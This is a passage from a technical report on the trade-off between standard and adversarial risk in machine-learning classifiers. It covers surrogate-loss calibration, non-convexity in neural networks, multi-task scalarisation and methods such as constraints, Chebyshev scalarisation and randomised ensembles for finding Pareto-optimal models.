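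Bao and colleagues illustrated the effect by fitting the best linear classifier to simulated data under two losses. With a shifted hinge loss, 10.4% of the inputs lay within 0.1 of the decision boundary, close enough for the attack to succeed. With a shifted ramp loss, which is like the hinge but stops rising for badly wrong predictions, only 1.2% did. The hinge classifier made fewer ordinary mistakes, so the two losses led to different compromises between accuracy and robustness.

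The published version of the paper defined calibration incorrectly and claimed that calibration always implies consistency. A corrigendum fixes the definition, withdraws that claim and reports that the main results still hold.

Other work extended the negative result beyond linear models. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) covers generalised linear models and a class of ReLU functions. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) adds neural networks and the class of all measurable functions. It also covers surrogates in which the adversary maximises the convex loss itself, as in adversarial training.

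In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) objected to how some of these papers count ties. If a score of exactly zero is an error for both labels, convex losses fail even without an adversary, for example on a single input whose two labels are equally likely. They instead counted a zero score as a prediction of the positive class, and reached the same conclusion for all measurable functions, that no convex margin loss is calibrated under attack. No such loss is consistent either, since consistency requires calibration.

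There are two exceptions, and both exclude inputs where the two labels are equally likely. Bao and colleagues found that convex losses can be calibrated under Massart's noise condition, which keeps the probability of each label at least a fixed distance from one half at every input. Meunier and colleagues proved that if some classifier has zero adversarial error, any margin loss that is calibrated in the ordinary sense is also consistent under attack. Overlapping Gaussian classes satisfy neither condition, because the two labels are equally likely wherever the classes are equally dense.

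Some non-convex losses avoid the problem. The ordinary sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^{s})$ at margin $s$, isn't calibrated under attack, because its expected value is $\tfrac12$ for every score when both labels are equally likely. Shifting it to the right by any positive amount gives scores near zero a higher expected loss than confident ones at such inputs, and both papers show that the shifted loss is calibrated. But it isn't convex, so a sweep over weights isn't guaranteed to find the surrogate's whole frontier.

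Meunier and colleagues left open whether the shifted losses are also consistent. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that Frank and Niles-Weed have since characterised which surrogate risks are consistent for every data distribution. It also notes that such results don't describe how quickly classification error approaches its minimum as the surrogate risk approaches its own.

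No training run reaches the exact minimum, so it is useful to bound a model's excess adversarial error, compared with the best in its class, in terms of its excess surrogate risk. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions that hold for most model classes used in practice, no useful bound of this kind exists when the adversary maximises a convex loss or the unshifted sigmoid. It does obtain bounds for the $\rho$-margin loss, a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to $\rho$, with linear models and networks with one hidden layer.

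### Choosing the threshold after training

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, argue that this is no reason to give up convex losses, because the problem comes from always splitting the scores at zero.

In their counterexample, the input is $1$ or $-1$, the label is a fair coin toss in both cases, and the adversary can turn either input into the other. The lowest possible adversarial error is $\tfrac12$, which a constant classifier achieves. A model that gives input $1$ a score of $0.001$ and input $-1$ a score of $-0.001$ has almost the minimum convex risk, because its scores are almost zero. But its adversarial error is 1, because the adversary can always pick the input whose score has the wrong sign. Moving the classification threshold from 0 to 0.002 makes the model a constant classifier and lowers its error to $\tfrac12$.

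They prove that this always works for a norm-bounded adversary and a large family of convex losses. For the logistic loss, if a model's adversarial risk is within $\Delta$ of the minimum over all measurable functions, its adversarial zero-one error at the best threshold is within about $1.22\sqrt{\Delta}$ of the minimum. To prove this, they write the adversarial convex risk as an integral, over all thresholds, of adversarial zero-one errors that weight the two labels differently. A model that minimises the integral must be optimal at every threshold for the corresponding weighting. A threshold of zero can still fail for a model that is only nearly optimal.

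The bound is weak unless $\Delta$ is small. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 still allows an excess error of 0.12. The bound is also relative to the minimum over all measurable functions, and a linear model may be far from that minimum however well it is trained. The theorem doesn't contradict the negative results, because those fix the threshold at zero in advance.

The theorem covers only the case $\lambda=0$, where only adversarial risk counts, and not a weighted sum of two surrogate risks. Even a surrogate that worked perfectly for every weighted sum would lead only to classifiers that minimise weighted sums of the two error rates, so it could not lead to $b=1$ in the threshold example at $\varepsilon=2.5$ or to $c=0.1$ in the Wasserstein example.

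Moving the threshold can still do more than the theorem guarantees. In the one-dimensional example, logistic training returns only $b=0$ or a score of zero everywhere. But starting from any model with $w>0$, shifting the threshold by hand and measuring both error rates at each step recovers every Pareto-optimal classifier at both budgets, including those that no weight selects. With more than one input, shifting the threshold moves the boundary without turning it, so this method reaches only some of the classifiers in the class.

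## Neural networks

The convexity proof in the second section requires the prediction to be affine in the parameters, which isn't true of a network with a trained hidden layer. The smallest example is the network $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ from the third section, with the data point $x=1$, $y=1$. The weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ fit the point perfectly, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ doesn't, so even $\mathsf{SR}$ isn't convex, and weakening the adversary can't restore convexity.

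The weighted sum isn't convex either, for any $\lambda$ or $\varepsilon$. The weights $(2,0)$ and $(0,-2)$ both give the zero model, whose standard and adversarial risks are both 1. Their midpoint $(1,-1)$ predicts $-x$, which has a standard risk of 4 and an adversarial risk at least as high.

The frontier is the same as for linear regression (see the third section). With a single input, every local minimum of the weighted sum is also global, so a global minimum is fairly easy to find.

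### Bad local minima that come from the attack

With several inputs, adversarial training can have bad local minima that standard training doesn't. We work this out here for a network with one hidden unit, $f(x)=b\,a^{\mathsf T}x$, where the vector $a$ is the first layer and the number $b$ is the second. We use the running example from the fourth section, with noise variance 1, $\|\theta_0\|=1$ and a Wasserstein adversary, and set the budget to 0.5.

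Suppose $b=0$, so the network predicts zero. Small changes to $a$ and $b$ can only produce models that point roughly along $a$ or directly against it. By the small-step argument of the fourth section, all of these have a higher weighted sum than the zero model if

$$(1+\lambda)\,|\cos\varphi|<\varepsilon\sqrt2\approx0.71,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between $a$ and $\theta_0$. The network is then at a local minimum, although at this budget the zero model is never the global one. Without an adversary the right-hand side is zero and the trap doesn't exist.

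At an angle of 60°, the trap affects every weight below 0.41. A sweep that starts each run at this angle, with $b$ close to zero, finds the correct models for larger weights, down to one with risks of about $(1.17, 1.89)$. For smaller weights it returns the zero model, with risks $(2,2)$, although the real frontier continues without a break to $(1.33, 1.87)$. With ten inputs, over 98% of random directions for $a$ lead to the trap at $\lambda=0$. The problem disappears if there are enough hidden units for their weight vectors to span the input space, because small changes to the second layer can then move the model in any direction.

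### Networks that are too narrow

A narrow network can also have models that really are unsupported. Consider a single ReLU unit without an intercept, $f(x)=a\max(wx,0)$. It predicts zero for every negative input if $w$ is positive, and for every positive input if $w$ is negative. Half the data have $x=1$, with $y$ equally likely to be 0 or 2. The other half have $x=-1$ and $y=0.7$. A norm-bounded adversary can change $x$ by up to 0.5. The table, calculated for this example, gives the risks of four Pareto-optimal settings.

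| Side where the unit is on | Prediction at $x=\pm1$ on that side | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | 0.745 | 1.370 |
| Positive | 0.6 | 0.825 | 1.170 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.870 | 1.151 |
| Negative | 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.061 |

No weight selects the setting that predicts 0.5, because its weighted sum is lower than that of the setting that predicts 0.6 only if $\lambda$ is below 0.42, and lower than that of the negative-side setting only if $\lambda$ is above 0.69. Positive and negative $w$ give two families of models, and the frontier has a dent where one family replaces the other.

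Adding a second hidden unit removes the dent because the network can then respond on both sides at once. The result is the two-feature network from the second section, whose risks are convex in its output weights.

Something similar holds at any width. Averaging the outputs of two networks with $m$ hidden units each gives a network with $2m$ units. If the loss is convex in the prediction, each risk of the averaged network is at most the average of the two original risks, and the same is true of any other mixture. An unsupported model lies above a mixture of two other models' risk pairs, so some network of twice the width beats it on both risks. (This doesn't work for zero-one error, which isn't convex in the prediction.)

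### Several tasks competing for one hidden layer

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have argued about weighted sums for years. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analysed the question for linear networks in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*. In their model, $k$ regression tasks share inputs and a hidden layer $W$ with $q$ units, and each task has its own output weights $a_i$. The prediction for task $i$ is $x^{\mathsf T}Wa_i$, and the loss is squared error on the training data.

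If $q\ge k$, every task can reach its own least-squares fit, and the frontier is a single point. If $q<k$, the network is under-parametrised, and improving the fit for one task can worsen it for another. With $q=1$, the hidden layer produces one value per training example, and these values form a unit vector $s$. Write $\hat y_i$ for the least-squares predictions of task $i$. For that task, the network captures $\langle\hat y_i,s\rangle^2$ of the variation that a linear model could explain, so a larger value means a better fit.

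The squaring can make weighted sums miss some Pareto-optimal models. A task's output weight can reverse the sign of $s$, so $s$ and $-s$ are equally good for that task, and the set of achievable results forms up to $2^{k-1}$ surfaces. Where two surfaces meet, their slopes can differ. Selecting a model there would require two different sets of weights in the sum at once, so no weighted sum selects it.

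Hu and colleagues prove that for $q=1$, weighted sums reach the whole frontier if one can flip the signs of some of the $\hat y_i$ so that no two have a negative inner product. The condition is also necessary under technical assumptions about the frontier, which aren't needed for three tasks. For $q=k-1$, the same test applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products. The test for $q=1$ is hard to pass with many tasks. If the $\hat y_i$ are independent draws from a distribution symmetric about zero, the chance of passing is $2^{-O(k^2)}$.

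The paper's illustration has three tasks with $\hat y_i$ of roughly $(0.98,0,0.2)$, $(-0.49,-0.85,0.2)$ and $(-0.49,0.85,0.2)$. Every pair has a negative inner product. Flipping the sign of one vector makes two of these products positive and leaves the third negative. By this report's calculation, the direction $s=(0.93,0,-0.38)$ captures 0.69, 0.28 and 0.28 of the three tasks and is Pareto-optimal. But the directions $(0.87,0.5,0)$ and $(0.87,-0.5,0)$ capture 0.72, 0.36 and 0.36 when averaged together, so at every weighting at least one of them has a better weighted sum than $s$.

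Hu and colleagues name a different model as the unreachable one, the model that serves all three tasks equally. With these rounded vectors, it captures 0.22 of each task, while $s=(1,0,0)$ captures more of every task (0.96, 0.24 and 0.24). The equal model therefore isn't Pareto-optimal, but they are right that weighted sums miss part of this frontier.

They also tested real data, predicting three of the torques in a robot-arm data set with 40,000 training examples. They calculated the exact minimiser for each of 100,000 random sets of weights. The results clustered near the corners and edges of the frontier and left a large part of the centre empty. Because the minimisers were exact, solver failure can't explain the gap. Two specialised optimisers, MGDA and MGDA-UB, which combine the tasks' gradients to improve all tasks at once, found solutions in the centre.

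The evidence for the optimisers is weaker than the evidence against weighted sums. Hu and colleagues ran each optimiser from 300 random starts and left out runs where any task's error exceeded 1, which kept 198 MGDA runs and 240 MGDA-UB runs. Because they had standardised the data, an error above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. Changing that task's output weights would lower its error without affecting the other tasks, so the excluded runs, about a third for MGDA and a fifth for MGDA-UB, ended at models that weren't Pareto-optimal.

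With only two tasks, the sign test never fails, because flipping one sign is enough to pass it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a gap in a frontier with two risks. But it doesn't rule one out, because adversarial risk isn't a second regression task of this kind, and the single ReLU unit has a dent with just two risks.

### The case for plain weighted sums

Experiments on larger networks have often favoured weighted sums over more complex methods. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the sum of the task losses with equal weights, using standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. This matched or beat complex multi-task optimisers on popular supervised and reinforcement-learning problems. They suggest that many of these optimisers work partly as regularisers. Hu and colleagues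 report that Xin and colleagues (2022) likewise found no improvement from specialised optimisers over weighted sums with carefully tuned hyperparameters.

These results are compatible with Hu and colleagues' theorem. The theorem concerns whether weighted sums can find every model of a narrow network that is Pareto-optimal in training loss. The experiments compare the performance of trained networks, and a weighted sum can perform best even if it misses some Pareto-optimal models. The competing method may miss the same models, or the missed models may not score well.

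The main disagreement is over what explains the results. Xin and colleagues supported their case with a theory in which weighted sums can reach every point on the Pareto frontier. Hu and colleagues object that this requires convexity, which modern networks don't have. Width might explain the results better. Hu and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with $nk$ hidden units can fit $n$ examples of all $k$ tasks perfectly, so every choice of task weights leads to the same point.

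If permitted perturbations cannot move two training inputs with different labels to the same point, a wide enough network can correctly classify every permitted perturbation of every training input. Its standard and adversarial training errors are then both zero. Any trade-off between the two errors that such a network shows on test data must come from how it generalises or from a failure of training.

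### Convex programs for two-layer networks

Some networks can be trained by convex optimisation after a change of variables. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) builds on a theorem by Pilanci and Ergen for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Each hidden unit is on for some training inputs and off for the rest. Once this pattern is fixed, the unit's output on the training data is linear in its weights. The convex program therefore includes a separate linear piece for every possible pattern, with constraints that keep each piece consistent with its own pattern. The program has the same minimum as ordinary training with a penalty on squared weights if the network is wide enough. For $n$ training points, $n+1$ units always suffice.

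The number of patterns grows exponentially with the rank of the data, so in practice researchers use only a sample of them. For 40 points in the plane, there are in theory at most 11,239 patterns, but Bai and colleagues found that the loss barely improved once they had sampled 128.

An attack can change which units are on, and then the linear pieces no longer describe the network. Bai and colleagues deal with this by requiring each piece to keep its pattern under every permitted perturbation. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and with $D_i$ denoting the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each input where piece $i$ is on and a 0 elsewhere, the constraint on its weights $v_i$ is

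$$(2D_i-I)Xv_i\ \ge\ \varepsilon\|v_i\|_1 .$$

The constraint keeps every training input far enough from each unit's boundary that no attack can push the input across. This makes the problem convex, but it excludes networks whose units switch on or off within the attacker's reach, so the minimum is only an upper bound on that of the original adversarial training problem. A sweep over the weights of a weighted sum would therefore solve a convex problem at every weight but could still miss better networks.

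In *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization*, Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci (2024) avoid the problem by replacing the ReLU with a quadratic, $\sigma(u)=0.09u^2+0.5u+0.47$. The network's output is then quadratic in its input and linear in a matrix of coefficients. They prove that adversarial training against a Euclidean attack, with a penalty on the output weights, is equivalent to a convex program if the network is wide enough, and that $2(d+1)$ units are always enough for $d$ inputs. Their ReLU version uses Bai and colleagues' constraints.

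An argument added here also determines the shape of the frontier in the quadratic case. With $2(d+1)$ units and no penalty, the network can produce every matrix in a linear space. If the loss is convex in the prediction, both risks are convex in that matrix at every budget. Weighted sums therefore reach almost the whole frontier, even though neither risk is convex in the network's weights.

### How weights enter deep adversarial training

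People usually train deep networks by minimising a weighted loss with gradient descent. The simplest version mixes the clean and adversarial losses, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did in early work on adversarial training. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form, with weight $\beta$ on the adversarial loss and $1-\beta$ on the clean one. In our notation, $\lambda=(1-\beta)/\beta$.

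TRADES, a widely used method by Zhang and colleagues (2019), has a different second term. As *SORA* (2026) sets it out, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\beta\max_{\delta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the predicted class probabilities move under attack. The recommended weight for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, is $\beta=6$.

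This isn't a weighted sum of standard and adversarial risk, and its minimisers need not be Pareto-optimal for those two risks. Suppose the penalty were exactly $\mathsf{AR}-\mathsf{SR}$. With $\beta=6$ the objective would be $6\,\mathsf{AR}-5\,\mathsf{SR}$, which puts a negative weight on standard risk. Model C from the first section, with risks $(3,7)$, would score 27. A model with risks $(4,7.5)$ would score 25 and so be preferred, despite being worse on both risks. The actual penalty differs from this gap, but it also ignores the label, so it is zero for a model that is consistently wrong.

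Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that averaging the clean and adversarial losses can't get close to the best trade-off because their gradients, $g_c$ and $g_a$, point in conflicting directions. Their method adds a multiple of $g_c$ to $g_a$ to keep the angle between the update and $g_c$ within a chosen limit. If the angle between $g_a$ and $g_c$ is already within that limit, the method uses $g_c$ alone.

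Conflicting gradients don't show that a weighted average has failed. At a minimum of the weighted sum with positive $\lambda$, $g_a=-\lambda g_c$, so the gradients point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero. The same is true at every model on a smooth frontier apart from its ends. Xue and colleagues demonstrate the conflict with logistic regression on images of two digits, using the exact worst-case loss. But that problem is convex, and weighted sums of its two losses find almost every Pareto-optimal model.

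Their update is a weighted sum with a weight that changes at each step. They say that it avoids getting stuck when $g_a=-g_c$, but by their formula the multiplier is then 1 and the update is zero. Changing the weight during training could still lead gradient descent to a better solution, but that would be an improvement in optimisation and wouldn't show that fixed weights miss the frontier.

The reported improvements are large, although some of the attacks look weak. For a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.6%. Accuracy under PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, rose from 47.0% to 74.4% at a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range. But quadrupling the budget lowered the new model's PGD accuracy only to 70.3%. AutoPGD, a related attack, lowered accuracy to 63.0% at the original budget and 44.6% at the larger one, so PGD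 had missed many successful perturbations. The new method still leads under AutoPGD at the original budget, where the fixed average scored 40.0%. The comparison on CIFAR-10 covers only five fixed weights and six settings of the new method, too few to tell whether a method cannot reach part of the frontier or the settings tested were too widely spaced to show it.

### Reading a measured frontier

Exact minimisers obey a rule that needs no convexity. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ minimise the weighted sum at $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$. Each has a sum no larger than the other's at its own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

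$$(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\big(\mathsf{SR}(\theta_2)-\mathsf{SR}(\theta_1)\big)\le0 .$$

Raising the weight on standard risk therefore can't raise standard risk or lower adversarial risk. If either happens in a sweep, at least one minimisation failed, provided the measured risks are the same ones that training minimised. A more sensitive check is to compute every weighted sum for every model in the sweep. If the model trained at one weight has a higher weighted sum at that weight than another model does, training didn't find the minimum.

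Recent deep-learning sweeps don't always follow the rule. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes training with a randomly chosen budget for each example, where a number $M$ controls how often the budget is zero. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, raising $M$ from 1 to 2 increased clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and accuracy at a budget of 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. Accuracy also improved at all the budgets in between, so the $M = 2$ model dominated the $M = 1$ model. For a larger network, the same change produced the expected trade-off, raising clean accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowering accuracy at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%.

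The ResNet-18 result shows that neighbouring points in a sweep can be in the wrong order for reasons unrelated to the shape of the frontier. It doesn't prove that the solver failed, because training minimised a loss on training images while the table reports test accuracy, and small differences can also come from the random start. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a sweep over the margin in a constrained training problem produced the expected order for both a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, with clean accuracy falling as robust accuracy rose.

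A weak attack can create an apparent dent. Suppose a model has risks $(2,8.8)$ and its neighbours are A at $(1,11)$ and C at $(3,7)$ from the first section. The line between the neighbours passes through $(2,9)$, so the model is below it. If the attack on C finds an adversarial risk of only 6.4, the line passes through $(2,8.7)$ instead, and the model seems unsupported even though only C's risk is wrong.

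It is even harder to infer a frontier from collections of published models. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares clean accuracy with accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks. On ImageNet, a large image-classification data set, the robust models' accuracy at a budget of 4/255 ranges from 26% to 64% under attack and from 50% to 84% on clean images. Compared with standard models of the same or a similar architecture, they still lose substantial clean accuracy. But the models come from different training methods and architectures, so joining the best points doesn't give the frontier of any one class. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also cites theoretical work that gives reasons to doubt that robustness must reduce clean accuracy at all.

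To show that a deep model is unsupported, one has to show that it lies above a mixture of two other models and that it is Pareto-optimal. Showing that it lies above the mixture requires an upper bound on the adversarial risk of the other two models, but an attack gives only a lower bound. No sweep can establish that the model is Pareto-optimal. *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks* (2024) notes that the models on its measured frontier are Pareto-optimal only among the candidates found, and that other parameters of the same network might beat them.

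## Finding the models a weighted sum misses

Some ways of combining the two risks have level curves with corners or bends, instead of the straight lines of a weighted sum, so they can find models in a dent in the Pareto front.

The threshold classifier from the section on classification error, with $\mu=1$ and $\varepsilon=2.5$, is a good test case. A sweep over weights finds $b=0$, with risks $(0.159, 0.933)$, and the constant classifier, with risks $(0.5, 0.5)$, but misses $b=1$, with risks $(0.261, 0.843)$.

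### Setting a limit on one risk

The constraint method solves

$$\min_\theta\ \mathsf{SR}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathsf{AR}(\theta)\le c$$

for many values of $c$. It can reach every Pareto-optimal model $\theta^*$, because one can set $c=\mathsf{AR}(\theta^*)$. A permitted model with lower standard risk would then beat $\theta^*$ on one risk without being worse on the other, which contradicts Pareto optimality. The proof doesn't use convexity, so dents make no difference.

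In the example, increasing $b$ raises standard risk and lowers adversarial risk, so the method returns the smallest $b$ that meets the limit. With $c=0.843$, it returns $b=1$.

If several permitted models tie for the lowest standard risk, the method may return one that is only weakly Pareto-optimal. Choosing the tied model with the lowest adversarial risk avoids this, as in the third section.

Some limits also have no solution. In the example, every threshold has an adversarial risk of at least 0.5, so none satisfies $c=0.4$. Minimising each risk separately first helps to find the useful range of $c$.

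If both risks are convex, so is the constrained problem. For neural networks, people often enforce the constraint by adding a multiple of $\mathsf{AR}-c$ to the objective and adjusting the multiplier during training. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda et al., 2026) points out that this is algebraically a weighted sum with changing weights. In the threshold example, a solver that minimised this objective exactly would jump between $b=0$ and the constant classifier and never return $b=1$.

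A quadratic penalty fixes this. With $c=0.843$, the function

$$\mathsf{SR}+1.03\,(\mathsf{AR}-c)+2.5\,(\mathsf{AR}-c)^2$$

is lowest at $b=1$. (The numbers are worked out here. Optimisation textbooks call the general method the augmented Lagrangian.)

### Minimising the larger excess

The Chebyshev method starts from the lowest value that each risk can reach on its own, $\mathsf{SR}_{\min}$ and $\mathsf{AR}_{\min}$. It then minimises the larger of the two weighted excesses over these values:

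$$\max\big\{w_1(\mathsf{SR}(\theta)-\mathsf{SR}_{\min}),\ w_2(\mathsf{AR}(\theta)-\mathsf{AR}_{\min})\big\}.$$

We can select a Pareto-optimal model whose excesses are both positive by setting each weight to one divided by that model's corresponding excess. Both of its weighted excesses then equal 1, so their maximum is 1. A model with a smaller maximum would have both risks lower, which is impossible because the selected model is Pareto-optimal.

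The excesses at $b=1$ are 0.103 and 0.343, so a weight ratio $w_1/w_2$ of 3.34 selects that classifier. The table compares the settings that select each classifier under the three methods.

| Classifier | Weighted sum, $\lambda$ | Constraint, $c$ | Chebyshev, $w_1/w_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0$ | above 1.27 | 0.933 or more | infinite |
| $b=1$ | none | 0.843 | 3.34 |
| $b=2$ | none | 0.654 | 0.59 |
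| Constant | below 1.27 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each of the two ends needs a zero weight because one of its excesses is zero. Subtracting slightly lower reference values makes both excesses positive, so positive weights reach the ends too.

Ties can again produce weakly Pareto-optimal models. In the first section's table, the lowest risks are 1 and 6, so model C, with risks $(3,7)$, has excesses of 2 and 1. A new model with risks $(3,8)$ would have excesses of 2 and 2. At equal weights the two models tie because their largest excess is the same, although C has a lower second risk and the same first risk. Choosing the tied model with the smallest sum of risks avoids the problem.

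*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* uses a variant called Pascoletti–Serafini scalarisation. It minimises a number $t$ while keeping each objective at or below a reference value plus $t$ times a fixed positive amount. With the reference values above, and $1/w_1$ and $1/w_2$ as the fixed amounts, this is the Chebyshev problem rewritten to remove the kink. It's convex if both risks are. Unlike the constraint method, it never sets a limit that no model can meet, because $t$ can always grow.

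Another way to remove the kink is to replace the maximum of the two weighted excesses, $u$ and $v$, with

$$\tau\log\big(e^{u/\tau}+e^{v/\tau}\big),\qquad \tau>0.$$

This exceeds the maximum by at most $\tau\log 2$. It increases with both risks when the weights are positive, so its minimisers are always Pareto-optimal and the problem with ties disappears. For large $\tau$, however, the function behaves like a weighted sum and can again miss Pareto-optimal models. With $w_2=1$, for example, a weight $w_1$ of about 2.44 selects $b=1$ when $\tau=0.1$, but no value of $w_1$ selects it when $\tau=1$.

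Rescaling the risks, mentioned in the third section, works similarly. Minimising $\lambda\,\mathsf{SR}^2+\mathsf{AR}^2$ selects $b=1$ at $\lambda\approx3.13$ but doesn't select $b=2$ for any $\lambda$. Using fourth powers instead selects $b=2$ at $\lambda\approx5.5$. As the power grows, the method approaches the Chebyshev method with reference values of zero.

### Choosing between models at random

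A system could also keep several models and draw one at random for each input, using model $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$. Its standard risk is the average of the models' standard risks, so it is linear in the probabilities. If the adversary knows the probabilities but not the draw, adversarial risk is

$$\mathsf{AR}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\alpha_i\,\ell(\theta_i;(x+\delta,y))\Big].$$

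For a fixed perturbation, the sum is linear in the probabilities $\alpha$, so adversarial risk is convex in $\alpha$ by the same proof as in the second section. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) proves this convexity for zero-one error. The result holds for any classifiers, including deep networks, and for any closed and bounded set of perturbations.

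A mixture of two models therefore has adversarial risk on or below the straight line between them, which fills any dent. In the threshold example, using $b=0$ with probability 0.70 and the constant classifier with probability 0.30 gives a standard risk of 0.261, the same as $b=1$. The mixture's adversarial risk is 0.803, compared with 0.843 for $b=1$. This value is exactly on the line because an attack can't change the constant classifier's mistakes, so the adversary loses nothing by targeting only $b=0$.

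The argument also covers a Wasserstein adversary, because the expected loss under any fixed shift of the data is linear in the probabilities. In the earlier Wasserstein counterexample, the classifier that the weighted sum missed had a standard risk of 0.137 and an adversarial risk of 0.219. A mixture of its two neighbours in the table has the same standard risk and an adversarial risk of at most 0.212.

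A mixture can even fall below the line if the adversary can't fool both models with the same perturbation. Suppose two classifiers each have adversarial risk 0.5, and on 20% of the data an attack can fool either one but not both at once. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss lowers adversarial risk to 0.4.

Dbouk and Shanbhag show that mixing two classifiers beats the more robust one if and only if the share of such data is larger than the difference between their adversarial risks. When mixing helps, the only best choice is the equal mixture, which uses each classifier with probability one half. Their formula for adversarial risk has at most one kink, at that probability. Since standard risk is linear, the frontier of these mixtures has at most two straight pieces. A solver sweeping the weights would therefore usually return one of the two classifiers or the equal mixture. The other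 mixtures on the frontier lie on the lines between them.

This theory also helps explain why an earlier defence failed. Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved that some randomised classifier beats any deterministic one in a game where the adversary is penalised for perturbing inputs, and they proposed training two classifiers and mixing them. Dbouk and Shanbhag report that two groups later broke this defence with stronger attacks. Its second classifier had an adversarial risk of 1, and its supposedly best mixture used probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which can't be a unique optimum under Dbouk and Shanbhag's theorem.

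Their own training method gave better results. Compared with a single adversarially trained network, drawing one of four networks at random raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.96% to 83.54% and its accuracy under attack from 48.72% to 52.13%. A deterministic ensemble that ran all four networks reached 85.07% and 52.15%. Randomising was no more accurate or robust than combining the networks, but it needed a quarter of the computation for each prediction.

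### If the adversary sees the draw

An adversary who sees which model the system has drawn can attack that model directly. Adversarial risk then becomes the average of the models' adversarial risks, so every mixture lies on the straight line. Mixing still fills dents, but it no longer gives the extra gain below the line. The threshold example doesn't change, because its mixture was already on the line.

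The formulas above cover only one attempt, and repeated attempts are a separate danger. If the system draws a new model for each attempt, an input that fools it half the time will succeed at least once in five tries with probability 0.97.

Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomised binary classifier, some deterministic classifier has adversarial risk at least as low. This result applies to adversarial risk alone.

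To see why, let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier predicts the positive class. Each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that predicts the positive class when $h(x)>t$. If $t$ is chosen uniformly, the average adversarial risk of these classifiers equals that of the randomised classifier, so at least one of them has a risk no higher.

The same averaging works for standard risk, but the best $t$ for one risk can be bad for the other. For the mixture in the threshold example, $h(x)$ is 0.70 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Any $t$ below 0.70 gives $b=0$, and any larger $t$ gives the constant classifier. These are the two models we started with, and neither matches the mixture on both risks.

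Some uses rule out a random draw, such as lending, where identical loan applications may have to get the same answer. The mixture also achieves its standard risk of 0.261 only on average. It sends three inputs in ten to a classifier that ignores them and is right half the time. Anyone who can't accept this needs a single deterministic model such as $b=1$, and needs the constraint or Chebyshev method to find it.

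If the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error is, we can average the models' predictions instead of drawing a model at random, as the previous section did for two networks. Both risks are then no higher than those of the random mixture.

### Deciding where to look next

Evenly spaced settings can waste many runs. *ROBBO* (Boffadossi, Leonesio and Fagiano, 2025) chooses each new point using what the earlier ones reveal about the frontier. Adversarial risk falls along the frontier as standard risk rises, so the stretch between two known points must lie inside the rectangle with those points at opposite corners. The algorithm searches where the uncertainty is largest and stops once the worst possible error is within a preset tolerance.

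To find a new point, the algorithm fixes the difference between the two objectives, each measured in units of its tolerance, and then makes both as small as possible. This also works inside a dent. If the objectives range over $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ and the tolerances are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, the number of points needed is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac14\left(\frac{\Delta_1}{\delta_1}+\frac{\Delta_2}{\delta_2}\right)\right\rceil+1.$$

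For the threshold example with a tolerance of 0.02 on each risk, that is 11 points. Boffadossi and colleagues count 40 for the constraint method, partly because they assume it approximates each unsampled point by the nearest sampled one, while their own method estimates a continuous curve. The guarantee also requires the frontier to be continuous.

They compared the algorithm with ten evenly spaced weights on a chemical reactor problem that trades production against cost. With the same number of runs, the weighted sums left a large part of the frontier with no points. This is good evidence against evenly spaced weights, but not necessarily against weighted sums, since evenly spaced weights can produce bunched points on a convex frontier too.

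*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* compares methods on the design of load-bearing structures, where dents are common. Designs with different numbers of holes form separate local frontiers, and the overall frontier can have a dent where the best designs switch from one local frontier to another. The narrow ReLU network in the previous section had a dent for the same reason.

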